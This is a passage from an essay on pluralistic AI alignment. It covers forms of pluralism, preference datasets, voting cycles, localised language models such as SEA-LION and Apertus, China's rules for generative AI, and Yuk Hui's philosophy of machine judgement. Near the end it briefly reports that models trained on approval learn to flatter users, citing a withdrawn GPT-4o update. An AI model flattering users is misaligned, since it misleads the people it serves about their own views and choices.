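*Overton* pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable. A model has it if it presents all the reasonable answers in one response, so here it would describe all three arrangements and the case for each. The 90/8/2 model fails if it recommends only one arrangement at a time. But the designers have to decide which answers are reasonable. If they require support from a tenth of the population, all three arrangements qualify, but if they require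 a quarter, the care home does not. If they accept almost any answer, the model will give baseless claims the same standing as serious ones.

*Steerable* pluralism means that the model faithfully takes a given view on request. If the widow's son explains that his family values independence above everything, the model should base its advice on that. The 90/8/2 model could pass this test, because its default recommendation doesn't matter here. Personalised assistants are also a form of steerable pluralism. The main risk is stereotyping, since a request to answer like a Japanese person can lead the model to treat more than 120 million people as if they all thought alike.

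*Distributional* pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as the population does, so in a hundred responses it would recommend family about 50 times, paid help 30 times and a care home 20 times. One way to measure how far a model falls short is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences:

½ × (|0.90 − 0.50| + |0.08 − 0.30| + |0.02 − 0.20|) = ½ × (0.40 + 0.22 + 0.18) = 0.40

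This means 40 of every 100 answers would have to change for the model to match the population. A match is useful to a researcher who wants to test a survey on a model before paying real respondents. It would be strange in an adviser, because the widow's son would get a recommendation chosen at random.

Even a distance of zero would not show which arrangement is right, because the figures 50, 30 and 20 record what people think, and people can be wrong. A model perfectly calibrated to American opinion in the 1950s would have condemned interracial marriage almost every time, while one perfectly calibrated to opinion today would nearly always accept it. Gabriel argues more generally that nobody can work out what AI ought to do just by studying what people already do or believe. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a distributional model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.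 They suggest limiting it to reasonable answers, but somebody would still have to decide what is reasonable.

### Training on disagreement

A model can't learn from disagreements that are missing from its training data. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, complain that preference data have come disproportionately from Western, English-speaking people. Even PRISM, a 2024 dataset that covers 75 countries, drew over 40 per cent of its participants from the United States and Britain.

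*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which keeps each person's preferences separate instead of merging them. Agarwal and colleagues report that it covers 3,500 people in five countries. Its languages include French, Italian, Hindi and Portuguese, which earlier datasets had largely neglected.

The researchers also changed the answers that people choose between. If a tuned model writes two replies about the widow, both will probably recommend living with family, so people can choose between them only on style. The researchers used *negatively correlated sampling*, which makes similar answers less likely to appear together. A reply in favour of family would then tend to appear beside one in favour of something else, and people's choices would reveal more about their values.

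Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset, PLURAL, from the Integrated Values Survey, which has responses from 156,658 people in 92 countries. They selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, in proportion to the country's mix of sex, age and education. They used language models to turn each person's survey answers into realistic dilemmas, each with a response the person would probably prefer and one they would probably reject, which produced about 500,000 examples. The synthetic data kept much of the difference between countries. The researchers tested this by training a classifier to guess which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4 per cent of the time with the original survey answers and 78.0 per cent with the synthetic data, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

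The researchers then used DPO to tune separate versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the models on 900 dilemmas, such as whether to pay bonuses equally or by merit. Another language model scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared the averages with national scores from an older study of managers. Tuning reduced the error by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India). Telling the untuned model which country the user came from reduced it by only 1.4 to 6.3 per cent.

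The researchers also asked 104 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. The estimated probability of choosing the tuned model over the original was 66 per cent, although the result for Brazil alone, 58 per cent, could have been chance. When another 72 people in India and Brazil compared the tuned model with one tuned on Community Alignment, its overall advantage was not statistically significant. The researchers had picked dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the difference in everyday use is probably smaller.

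Despite these gains, the tuned models remained very similar to one another, keeping only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' real profiles. *Supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate good answers without comparing them with rejected ones, kept 30 per cent.

Tuning models to different countries can greatly reduce their error even if the models stay alike. Suppose two countries score 5 and 6 on some scale, and the untuned model scores 3.5. After tuning, the first country's model scores 4.4 and the second's scores 4.6. The average error has halved, from 2 to 1, but the models are only 0.2 apart while the countries are 1 apart. Most of the improvement came from a shift that both models share. Something similar may have happened with PLURAL, so a lower error is weak evidence that the Indian model became specifically Indian. A better test would be whether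 it fits India's profile more closely than the Japanese model does.

Other researchers train models for the Overton form. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, gathered views from several models, each tuned for a community, and used another model to merge them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses RLHF to teach one small model to present several views by itself. A single model is simpler to run, but users may find it harder to learn whose views the designers included.

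On average, the PLURAL models barely moved towards the national scores on equality between men and women. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety training may be the reason, because matching some countries more closely could require a model to endorse unequal rights to work. Their dataset includes such views, along with justifications of bribery, because they decided not to filter respondents' answers. More survey data will not settle whether a model that resists these views is culturally biased or behaving well, so developers have to decide.

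### Rankings that go in a circle

Developers could try to add up people's values fairly instead of choosing between them. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) represent the "will of humanity" as a table with a row for each person. They acknowledge that turning the table into a single decision requires a rule for combining the rows, but they do not commit to one.

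There is a mathematical reason why such a rule is hard to find. Suppose the widow has three children, who rank the options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest | Family | Paid help | Care home |
| Middle | Paid help | Care home | Family |
| Youngest | Care home | Family | Paid help |

The eldest and youngest children prefer family to paid help. The eldest and middle prefer paid help to a care home. But the middle and youngest prefer a care home to family. Each child's preferences are consistent, but the majority's go in a circle. If the children vote on two options at a time, the order decides the result. If they first choose between family and paid help, family wins but then loses to the care home. If they first choose between paid help and the care home, paid help wins but then loses to family.

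Preference tuning hides this problem. A reward model gives each answer a single score, and these scores cannot represent a cycle in which each of three options beats the next. Given these three equal majorities, a standard reward model would score all the options the same, as if the family were indifferent, even though each child has preferences.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result. With three or more options, no rule based only on people's rankings can always give a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions. The group must prefer one option to another if everyone does, its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's ranking may always decide the outcome. Gabriel concludes that social choice theory can't settle the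 deeper questions of alignment, though he thinks a vote can still make a decision legitimate.

Arrow's theorem does not apply if the rule also counts how strongly people feel, as Yudkowsky's does. But then somebody has to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's and decide how to combine them. Suppose that plan A is worth 9, 9 and 1 to the three children, while plan B is worth 5 to each. Plan A has the higher average, 6.3 against 5, but plan B is better for whoever does worst. Sorensen and colleagues describe a formula with a setting, α, that covers both rules:

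welfare = (average of each person's value raised to the power 1 − α)^(1/(1 − α))

At α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as α grows, the result approaches the value for the worst-off person. At α = 1, it is defined separately as the cube root of the product of the three values, which is 4.3 for plan A and 5 for plan B, so B already ranks higher. Designers who use the formula have to state how much inequality they will accept, and they must decide that amount on other grounds.

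A chatbot can often avoid combining people's values by presenting several views or following the user's own. But an AI agent has to combine them when it signs a contract with a care home, and so does a company when it decides what its model should refuse to do for anyone.

### Many centres of oversight

In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The group includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They treat Yudkowsky's proposal as a forerunner but do not assume that ideas of flourishing lead to one coherent endpoint. They want *polycentric* governance, in which many legitimate bodies oversee AI and communities can adapt it to their own values. They also mention related proposals based on "thick" values, which take account of the practices and roles behind people's preferences.

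*Positive Alignment* argues that safety rules already contain values that developers don't acknowledge. Few people object when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but the same model may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, which is also an ethical choice. That is a good reason to discuss such values openly, but the paper is a research agenda rather than a tested system, and its argument does not yet provide a method for choosing better values.

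An AI system that promotes flourishing could easily become paternalistic. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore distinguish guidance that users have agreed to from goals that others impose on them. A gambler asking an assistant to hold him to his resolution to stop is different from a company deciding that all its users should gamble less. Consent is harder to establish when a school or a religious community chooses the assistant for its members, some of whom may disagree with the values the assistant promotes.

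Laukkonen and colleagues expect a few institutions to keep building the most capable base models. They want these models to be as universal and adaptable as possible, so that countries and communities can adjust them to local values. Hui would probably call this one technology in many local versions, like the wheel in Leroi-Gourhan's example, which is still a wheel with or without spokes.

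## 2023–2026: AI models built for particular languages and cultures

Jacaranda Health, which runs a maternal health platform in East Africa, needed a language model that could answer questions in Swahili. It trained Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download, on another 322 million tokens of Swahili text and tuned it on questions about health, farming and other local subjects. In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2024) welcomes the resulting model, UlizaLlama, because a closed model would have left Jacaranda with whatever values the provider had chosen.

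UlizaLlama is a *localised model*, one built or adapted for a particular language, country or culture. Jacaranda changed the training text and the tuning but kept Meta's architecture. Other developers have changed more. The kind of change matters for Hui's argument because he counts technologies as different only if they differ in purpose and concept.

### What developers can change

Developers can make a language model local at several levels. The training text supplies its vocabulary and most of its facts, and the tokenizer splits text into the units the model processes. Preference data and written rules steer its answers, and evaluations define what counts as an improvement. Owners decide who may use or alter the model, and access to hardware limits who can train one.

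The tokenizer is the least visible of these layers. It has a fixed vocabulary of words and fragments, so text in a language with few entries breaks into many small pieces. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, has this problem with its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asia. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the latest ones, which start from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and keep Nvidia's tokenizer. For Tamil, Lao and Khmer, that tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as AI Singapore's earlier one. A window of 128,000 tokens therefore holds only about as much Tamil as 25,600 tokens did before, and anyone who pays by the token pays about five times as much for the same text. The developers postponed replacing the tokenizer because that would have required changing the parts of the network that read and write tokens.

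The table compares these models with the Swiss model Apertus and the first version of Jais, an Arabic model that the Abu Dhabi company G42 and its partners released in 2023.

| Layer | SEA-LION-v4.8 | Apertus (2025) | Jais (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 30 and 120 billion parameters | 8 and 70 billion | 13 billion |
| Starting point | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 | From scratch | From scratch |
| Training text | 150 billion extra tokens for the smaller model, 33.5 billion for the larger | 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, about 40 per cent of them not English | About 395 billion tokens, 116 billion of them Arabic |
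| Tokenizer | Nvidia's | Adapted from one by the French company Mistral | Its own |
| Guide for answers | Example answers and a larger Nvidia model | Example answers, plus a Swiss AI Charter for controversial topics | Example answers in Arabic and English |
| Local tests | SEA-HELM, in seven languages | Include questions about Switzerland | Mostly standard tests in Arabic |
| Access | Public weights | Public weights, code and data scripts | Public weights |
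| Chips | Nvidia | Nvidia, in a Swiss public supercomputer | Cerebras, an American company |

Text in a local language need not contain local ideas. About a quarter of the distinct Arabic text used to train Jais was text the developers had machine-translated from English. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier SEA-LION model whose second stage of tuning used 7.3 million pairs of instructions and answers. Models from Google and Alibaba wrote 5 million of these pairs in Southeast Asian languages. The team also collected some examples from native speakers, but a Thai user of that model may often read fluent Thai that follows Google's idea of a good answer.

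SEA-LION-v4.8 depends more directly on its supplier. During tuning, a 550-billion-parameter Nvidia model scored the smaller models' answers token by token, and the smaller models learned to match its token predictions. AI Singapore then merged the tuned models with Nvidia's own.

The extra training helped most where Nvidia's models had been weakest. On SEA-HELM, a set of tests that native speakers help to write, the larger model's average rose from 49.3 to 63.4, with Burmese rising from 5 to 31 and Tamil from 22 to 56. Its cultural scores rose in all seven languages. But the smaller model scored lower on culture than one of the Nvidia models it was meant to improve on, with 49 against 66 in Thai and 50 against 63 in Vietnamese. Most of these cultural tests measure knowledge of how things in a culture are related, so even a high score would not show that a model shares anyone's values.

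Apertus depends less on foreign companies. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they used only openly available text and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI collection, even if the owners opted out after the site had been copied. The model's charter appeals to Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus. In practice this probably means laying out several positions on a disputed question, which many American models do too.

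Version 1.5 of Apertus appeared on 24 July 2026, and CSCS (2026) presents it as a step towards a "sovereign AI infrastructure". According to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, some early users called the first version "unusable". People have since downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but its weaknesses on key tasks still make it hard for it to compete.

### Values that a state chooses

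China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, require companies that offer these services to the public to uphold core socialist values. The Communist Party's official list has twelve of these values, including prosperity, harmony, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. The measures also ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image.

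A technical standard of February 2024 turned this into a test. Developers had to write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Their model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of another set, which included questions about China's political system, history and culture. The second limit prevented developers from passing with a model that avoided every sensitive subject. A national standard has since replaced this one.

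These values are local in the sense that the Chinese government has chosen them for its territory. Tibetan herders had no say in them. Socialism came from Europe, which is partly why Hui regards Chinese Marxism as a form of Westernisation.

The values also seem easy to separate from the rest of the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, retrained to answer questions the original avoided, such as those about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Perplexity reported that the model reasoned about as well as before. If so, Chinese law had changed which questions the model would answer but little else about it.

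### Measuring a model's values

It is harder to show that a localised model has different values from its parent than to show that it writes better Burmese. The country models that Agarwal and colleagues tuned moved closer to national survey scores but remained very similar to one another. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that general models also gave similar answers when asked to represent different countries. These answers lay near the middle of almost every scale and differed markedly from the human data.

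The tests may also be unreliable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five general models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all of which newer models have since replaced.

They first checked whether trivial changes to a survey affected the answers. The models answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys, with the options in ascending or descending order and with replies as numbers or as words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Adjacent options on a four-point scale are a third of the scale apart, so a model that moves one step in the same direction on only a third of the questions shifts by 0.11 on average. Its answers would then seem to reflect another country's opinions because the order of the options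 had changed.

The researchers also looked for values that models express indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in pairs with opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the models to judge 600 pairs. Asking the models for reasons before their ratings strongly affected their preferences between long-term and short-term thinking (0.77) but barely affected their attitudes to hierarchy (0.015).

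Another experiment tested whether a few cultural traits predict the rest. The researchers grouped 65 countries by six cultural dimensions, then by only some of those dimensions. Groups based on one or two dimensions matched the six-dimension groups little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the result is evidence against the dimensions more than against the models.

Finally, the researchers asked the models to answer as people from 15 countries would, which is what steerable pluralism requires. With a standard prompt, the distance between models and humans was 6.14 times the average distance between one country's people and another's. An optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94. Part of the gap may arise because the comparison sets a model's single choice per question against national averages, which blend many people and so tend to lie close together. A single German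 would also often be further from the German average than the French average is.

In their last example, Khan and colleagues revisit an earlier study in which GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others. They also found unequal values when the model had to choose, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that every time.

They do not conclude that such tests are worthless. But a government that claims its model has national values, or a critic who claims it has American ones, should first check that the result holds when the answer options are reordered. Scores on China's question banks need the same check.

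In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) doubts that cultures have separate sets of values to measure. Younas argues that ethical ideas arise when cultures meet, and cites as evidence the themes shared by over 100 sets of AI principles, such as fairness and privacy. This evidence is thin because it relies on Younas's own reading of keywords.

### Varshney's library of duties

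Varshney, who works at IBM, wants communities to supply values in their own form. He argues that companies that align closed models resemble colonial powers, because they treat one morality as valid for everyone and give users no real way to change it. He also objects that they express morality as commandments, an objection that would apply to the Swiss charter.

He takes his alternative from Hindu ethics, which distinguishes *sādhāraṇa-dharma*, what is right for everyone, from *viśeṣa-dharma*, what is right for a particular person in a particular situation. Telling the truth is right for everyone, but under *viśeṣa-dharma* a doctor may lie to a patient to prevent a shock.

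His design starts with an open model. Communities would contribute stories, art or rules, and engineers would turn these into small add-ons by a method called *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). A model stores its parameters in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves a table W as it is and adds the product of two narrow ones:

new W = W + B × A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many, so training them is much cheaper. Varshney illustrates why cost matters with a story from the *Mahābhārata*. Ekalavya, a tribal youth refused by a royal teacher, teaches himself archery in front of the teacher's statue. The teacher then demands as a fee his right thumb, which he needs for archery. Open models could likewise be useless to poor communities if using them costs too much.

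A public library would hold the add-ons so that people could revise or dispute them. For each request, a program called an *orchestrator* would choose one or more add-ons based on the user's circumstances. Varshney suggests using a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that tries different choices and learns from their scores which works best in each situation.

The score is a problem. Suppose a patient asks whether her treatment is working, and the library has one add-on that favours candour and another that favours comfort. If the score comes from patients' ratings, the orchestrator will learn to choose whichever add-on gives the answers patients like. Gabriel worried that reinforcement learning suits a morality based on maximising better than one based on rights. That worry applies here because the orchestrator maximises a score, even if the add-ons contain many duties. Varshney admits that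 auditing values that depend on context will require new methods. He adds that karma doesn't help, because the tradition contains few explanations of how it evaluates anyone.

Varshney also acknowledges that some critics would ignore Hindu ethics altogether because of the oppression of Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy, and that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify anti-Muslim vigilantism and laws. He sides with writers who think Hinduism can be separated from caste. But his library could include a caste code as easily as any other set of duties unless someone had the authority to reject it, and he does not specify who would.

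### A tracker that forgets

Zhu, Mah and Cho (2026) cite cosmotechnics directly in *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism*. Human-computer interaction (HCI) includes the design of apps that help people reflect on their lives, often by recording and displaying data. In 2025 they interviewed 18 Daoist priests, scholars and practitioners about how they reflect. Most lived in Singapore. One was an Italian priest with 45 years of practice, whose example fits Hui's view that people can acquire a locality by training.

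The researchers identified three dimensions of reflection. *Stillness* means quieting the mind and letting go of roles. *Resonance*, which draws on the idea of *ganying*, means paying attention to one's own state and to the situation. *Emergence* means adjusting to the body, to circumstances and to nature without trying to control them. One participant thought Daoists would question screen-time figures, because people fixate on the number and lose sight of the person.

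Zhu and colleagues propose that trackers erase their records at regular intervals. The owner of such a sleep tracker would have to judge last month's sleep by how she remembers feeling. This changes the device's purpose, but the idea doesn't depend on Daoism, since messaging apps already delete photographs after someone has seen them. Regular erasure would also be a bad design for a diabetic who needs months of readings.

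Zhu and colleagues also suggest trackers that gather more information, including seasonal, sensory and social data, and AI that captures emotions in context. This conflicts with their advice about forgetting. A device that records the season, who its owner is with and the owner's mood comes close to the totalization Hui warns about, however gently it presents the results. They have not built any of these devices, so nobody knows yet whether in practice they would tend more toward forgetting or totalization.

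### Local content or a different technology?

By Hui's criterion, most of these projects add local content to the same technology. UlizaLlama, SEA-LION and Jais have broadly similar designs, and all learn by predicting the next token. China's law restricts what such models produce. Varshney adds a component that chooses between values but leaves the base model and its objective unchanged. Zhu and colleagues come closest to technodiversity because they start by asking what a device is for, but their work is still a proposal.

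Apertus is a partial exception, because its developers changed the training objective. Normally, training penalises a model for every token it predicts badly. The *Goldfish* objective leaves some tokens out of the penalty, so the model does not learn them from that passage. If it starts to recite the passage, it has to guess at each gap and soon departs from the original. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this prevented word-for-word recall even of texts shown to the model 128 times. A view about what developers owe to authors and the law therefore changed how the model learns. Hui's argument needs cases like this, but the moral view here does not rest on a cosmology, and a developer anywhere could adopt the method.

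There is still a good case that local content is enough. A pregnant woman in rural Kenya needs an answer she can understand, and a machine built on a different concept would not necessarily give her a better answer. If Simondon was right that a machine's function allows only a few workable designs, it may also be unreasonable to expect each culture to have its own design.

Adapting an existing model also takes little computing power. The extra training of AI Singapore's smaller model used 32 chips for 114 hours, or about 3,700 chip-hours. Apertus, at its peak, used 4,096 chips, which is more than that every hour. Developers who adapt open models can also change suppliers. AI Singapore used models from Meta and Google for version 3 and from Nvidia for version 4.8, so no single company could end the project by withdrawing. Southeast Asian developers can therefore do some of what Hui means by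 adopting a technology for their own ends, although they still rely on a few foreign companies for models worth adapting.

Models built on a shared base can also serve different purposes. The training text for SEA-LION-v4.8 includes Balinese, and an irrigation society on Bali could use the model to help neighbouring farmers coordinate their planting. The society would then be using Nvidia's architecture for the purpose that the water temples serve. Hui would have to decide whether a difference in purpose is enough when the concept of the machine stays the same.

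## 2021–2026: Judgement, moral machines and Hui's account of alignment

An irrigation society that used a language model would still have to decide what to use it for and when to ignore its advice. Since the 1960s, critics of AI have argued that such decisions require judgement and that machines only calculate. Hui came to alignment through this argument. He agrees that judgement belongs to people, but he thinks the best-known critics are wrong about what machines cannot do.

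### Rules that need more rules

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), an American philosopher known for his lectures on Heidegger, attacked the AI of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programmers were trying to encode intelligence as facts and rules, but Dreyfus thought that expertise depends mainly on informal and unconscious processes, according to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*.

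A waiter who sees a customer patting his pockets guesses that he wants to pay. A program would need a rule for this and another for when the first doesn't apply, because the customer may be looking for his glasses. The second rule has exceptions too. In 1781 Kant noticed the same regress in instructions for applying a rule, which are themselves rules that someone must apply. He concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but not learn from a rulebook.

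Neural networks avoid this difficulty because they learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules. *What Hegel Has to Teach Us About AI* (Blog of the APA, 2023) notes that Dreyfus's book can now look outdated, but complains that people who expect networks to match the mind rarely discuss what intelligence is. Dreyfus changed his argument in the 1992 edition. He accepted that networks don't need explicit rules, but doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs. That doubt was reasonable then, but it looks much weaker now that language models can explain the patted pockets after learning from text.

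In *On the Limit of Artificial Intelligence*, Hui (2021) recasts Dreyfus's dispute with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as a dispute between organism and mechanism, with Dreyfus defending an organic view of mind. If machines now behave somewhat like organisms, as Hui argued in 2019, that defence no longer identifies the limit of machines. Hui also cites Minsky's admission that there is no generally accepted theory of intelligence and that AI is only one way of modelling it. The limit of AI could then be the limit of one model of intelligence, rather than a list of tasks that computers will never perform.

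The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (2019), in *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, grants that machines can learn and beat people at sophisticated games but denies that they have judgement. In his book of the same year, he called what they do *reckoning*. Judgement, for Smith, requires caring whether one's picture of the world is true and taking responsibility for acting on it. A navigation system may reckon correctly from its map and still send a driver into a flooded road. The driver who brakes cares about the road more than the map. Engineers could add flood warnings, but Smith would presumably reply that the system would then have a better map but still nothing at stake.

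In his ChatGPT essay, Hui cites a different part of Smith's work, the view that machines have their own *intentionality*, or way of being about something, which need not be the human way. He thinks critics are wrong to assume that ChatGPT is merely mechanical and so cannot deal with meaning, and equally wrong to call it a failed imitation of human understanding. He therefore needs to identify a limit on machines that would hold even if they were very capable.

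### An end that nobody can calculate

Hui looked for that limit in art. *Yuk Hui. Art and Cosmotechnics* (Qiu, 2025), a review of his 2021 book, reports that Hui calls recursion the fundamental model for thinking and uses it to explain why machines can emulate intelligence. However, he holds that an algorithm can compute a database but not the world, which is incalculable, and that only humans can approach the unknown.

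Hui explained the difference to Schwabsky in the e-flux conversation. When someone asks an AI system for a poem, a calculable end determines the result. A Chinese landscape painter also works recursively, but towards an end that nobody can calculate. Schwabsky remarked that AI leaves no unfinished drafts. Hui answered that anyone could ask it for one, but being unfinished would then be the goal.

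This idea of the incalculable comes from Heidegger's *Being*, which is not one of the things that exist and so never appears as an object. In *A Conversation on Art and Cosmotechnics, Part 2*, Hui and Wood (2022) discuss how Heidegger found a way to Being in the paintings of Cézanne and Klee. Hui calls Being, God and *dao* *nonrational*, because reason can't demonstrate them but they don't contradict it. He gave Schwabsky a more familiar example, the geometric point. Geometry depends on points, but nobody has ever seen one, because a point has no width and any dot on paper has some.

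The example works against Hui, because computers can easily calculate with points even though a point cannot be shown. A graphics program stores a point as two numbers, such as (3, 2), and uses them to calculate its distance from other points. Hui's case then rests on Being and *dao*, which many engineers will not accept as evidence.

Hui doesn't offer those engineers a method. He told Wood that nobody could add the unknown to an algorithm as a parameter, and that if they could, it would close off thinking. Programmers can add randomness so that a model writes a different poem each time, but the program still calculates with the random numbers. Hui's remedy is an education of sensibility, in which people learn through art to respond to what they cannot grasp as an object. Qiu doubts that everyone would learn the same lesson from the cosmos. The Confucian Mencius sees its order as humane,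 whereas in the *Dao De Jing* heaven and earth treat all things as straw dogs, which people threw away after a ritual.

In an essay on the mystical, which e-flux excerpted, Hui wrote that machines had already triumphed over mechanism and that the mystical had only become "even more mystical". A new model could disprove the limit Dreyfus placed on machines but not Hui's, which is not a task that a machine could one day perform. For the same reason, nobody could use Hui's limit to find out whether a particular system should be trusted with a particular decision.

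### Descartes, Hume and Kant

In *Kant Machine*, Hui (2026) takes Kant as his guide to machine intelligence, morality and peace. He approaches intelligence through the old dispute between Descartes, who trusted reasoning from principles already in the mind, and Hume, who thought people learn from experience which things go together. On Hume's account, someone who has often seen lightning before thunder comes to expect thunder after lightning.

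421's *The Philosophy Behind Artificial Intelligence* describes the machines that Hui matches to Descartes and Hume. A *Cartesian machine* deduces conclusions from fixed rules, as symbolic AI did in the 1950s. A *Humean machine* finds probabilities in data, as when Uber sets a fare from a passenger's history and the number of cars nearby. The first can't go beyond its rules, and the second, on this account, can't predict anything it hasn't been fed.

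That last claim needs qualifying. A program that has seen only that 1 goes with 3 and 2 goes with 5 can fit a straight line and predict 21 for 10, which was not in its data. But it can do so only because a programmer told it to look for a line. This is close to Kant's own point that experience teaches us something only because the mind already has forms, such as time and causation, in which to order it. Hence Hui's statement, which 421 quotes, that intelligence "is neither rational nor empirical; it is transcendental". (Kant used "transcendental" for what makes experience possible in the first place.)

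Lee thinks actual networks blur the contrast between the first two machines. The neurons of McCulloch and Pitts performed logical operations, so the early neural network was already partly Cartesian. A modern language model has an architecture, a tokenizer and an objective before training starts, and these determine what can count as data or as an error. That makes it look fairly Kantian, with the large difference that engineers chose its forms and can replace them.

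Unlike the later Dreyfus, Hui doesn't think a machine needs a body to qualify. In a July 2026 interview with *Filosofie Magazine*, which Erasmus University Rotterdam summarises, he illustrates how an organism recovers from damage with a spider that loses two legs, regains its balance and walks on. Machines are becoming more organic in this sense, but they won't get flesh and blood, which he says would limit them more than help them.

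### The Kantian test

In Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a *moral Turing test*, in which the conversation is about morality. When Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a modified version in 2024, Americans rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those written by people. They could also often tell which explanations were GPT-4's, perhaps because those were better.

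Hui proposes treating "the Kantian Moral Test as the only veritable test" (quoted in Roome, 2026, *Book Review*), and thinks imitation is the wrong standard. For Kant, a moral agent has *autonomy*, meaning that it acts on a law it gives itself through reason. Fluent talk about right and wrong is not evidence of autonomy, since an actor can deliver a sermon without believing it.

A language model can go through the steps of Kant's procedure for checking a law. In Kant's example, a man who needs money considers promising to repay a loan although he knows he can't. Kant asks whether everyone could act on the same principle. If they did, nobody would believe such promises, and the man's plan would fail. But someone first has to describe the case. If a man breaks a promise to meet a friend because he is taking an injured child to hospital, his principle could be described as "break promises when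 convenient" or "save a life first". The procedure gives different answers for the two descriptions and doesn't determine which one to use. This is Kant's regress of rules again, and Hui accepts that morality cannot become a database of prescribed rules.

How anyone would conduct the Kantian test is less clear. Kant admitted that nobody can be certain, even from self-examination, that an action came from duty and not from hidden self-interest. People presume without checking that others are free, and hold them responsible. Hui's test is therefore a criterion for what moral agency would be, but nobody could use it to pass or fail a machine.

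### What Hui says about alignment

*Kant Machine* has a section on alignment and moral norms. As Lee reports the argument, Hui denies that persuasive moral language makes a machine a moral agent, or that alignment can neutrally encode values everyone shares. In the interview he went further and called alignment the wrong question, arguing that norms differ between cultures and even within a single country, and that a machine always follows rules someone else has imposed.

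His point about neutrality is correct. Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks a chatbot how to leave her parents' religion. The developers can have it answer, refuse or tell her to talk to her parents. Each choice favours somebody's view of what children owe their families, and even refusing would favour the parents. But alignment researchers had already said much of this, and Gabriel had also looked for principles that people with opposing views could accept. Lee, who agrees with Hui here, concludes that alignment is political, and that the important questions are how people negotiate norms and hold the responsible institutions to account. "The wrong question" seems too strong a description, because somebody still has to decide how the chatbot should respond to the girl.

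Hui also says that people cannot outsource judgement, either to weapons that select targets or to chatbots that tell us what we want to hear. Flattery is a standard alignment problem, because a model trained on people's approval learns to flatter them. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering. Better alignment would help with flattery but not in the same way with weapons, since even a system that never misidentified anyone would leave open who is responsible for the death. Armies can hand over target selection, so by "cannot" Hui must mean that people remain responsible when they do.

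Lee objects that appeals to national values treat divided communities as if they were homogeneous. In Ireland, for example, about two thirds of those who voted in a 1983 referendum backed a constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 about two thirds voted to remove it. A model aligned with "Irish values" would have had to change its position on abortion within 35 years, and each position would have gone against the views of about a third of voters. Hui's remark about norms within a single country suggests that he would accept Lee's objection. If so, he can't answer universal alignment by recommending that each nation align its own machines.

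### An algorithm for peace

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant calls for republican constitutions, a federation of free states and a right of foreigners to visit without hostile treatment. Hui asks whether a digital platform could compute such an order. According to Roome, he answers that it could not, because political principles that are each meant to apply to everyone come into conflict, and no algorithm can arbitrate between them. Roome quotes Hui's conclusion that "conflicts are necessary, but wars are not unavoidable".

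Hui nevertheless keeps the word "algorithm" and describes peace as a recursive process, in which people return to their laws and agreements after each conflict and revise them. Lee finds this more persuasive than the chapter on morality because it rejects the fantasy of a superintelligence that calculates peace from above. But he points out that Hui specifies no set of possible states, no rule for moving between them and no criterion for when the process is complete. The founders of the United Nations learned from the failure of the League of Nations without following an algorithm. Calling the process an algorithm adds little to the ordinary idea that politicians can learn from their mistakes.

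### The turnspit

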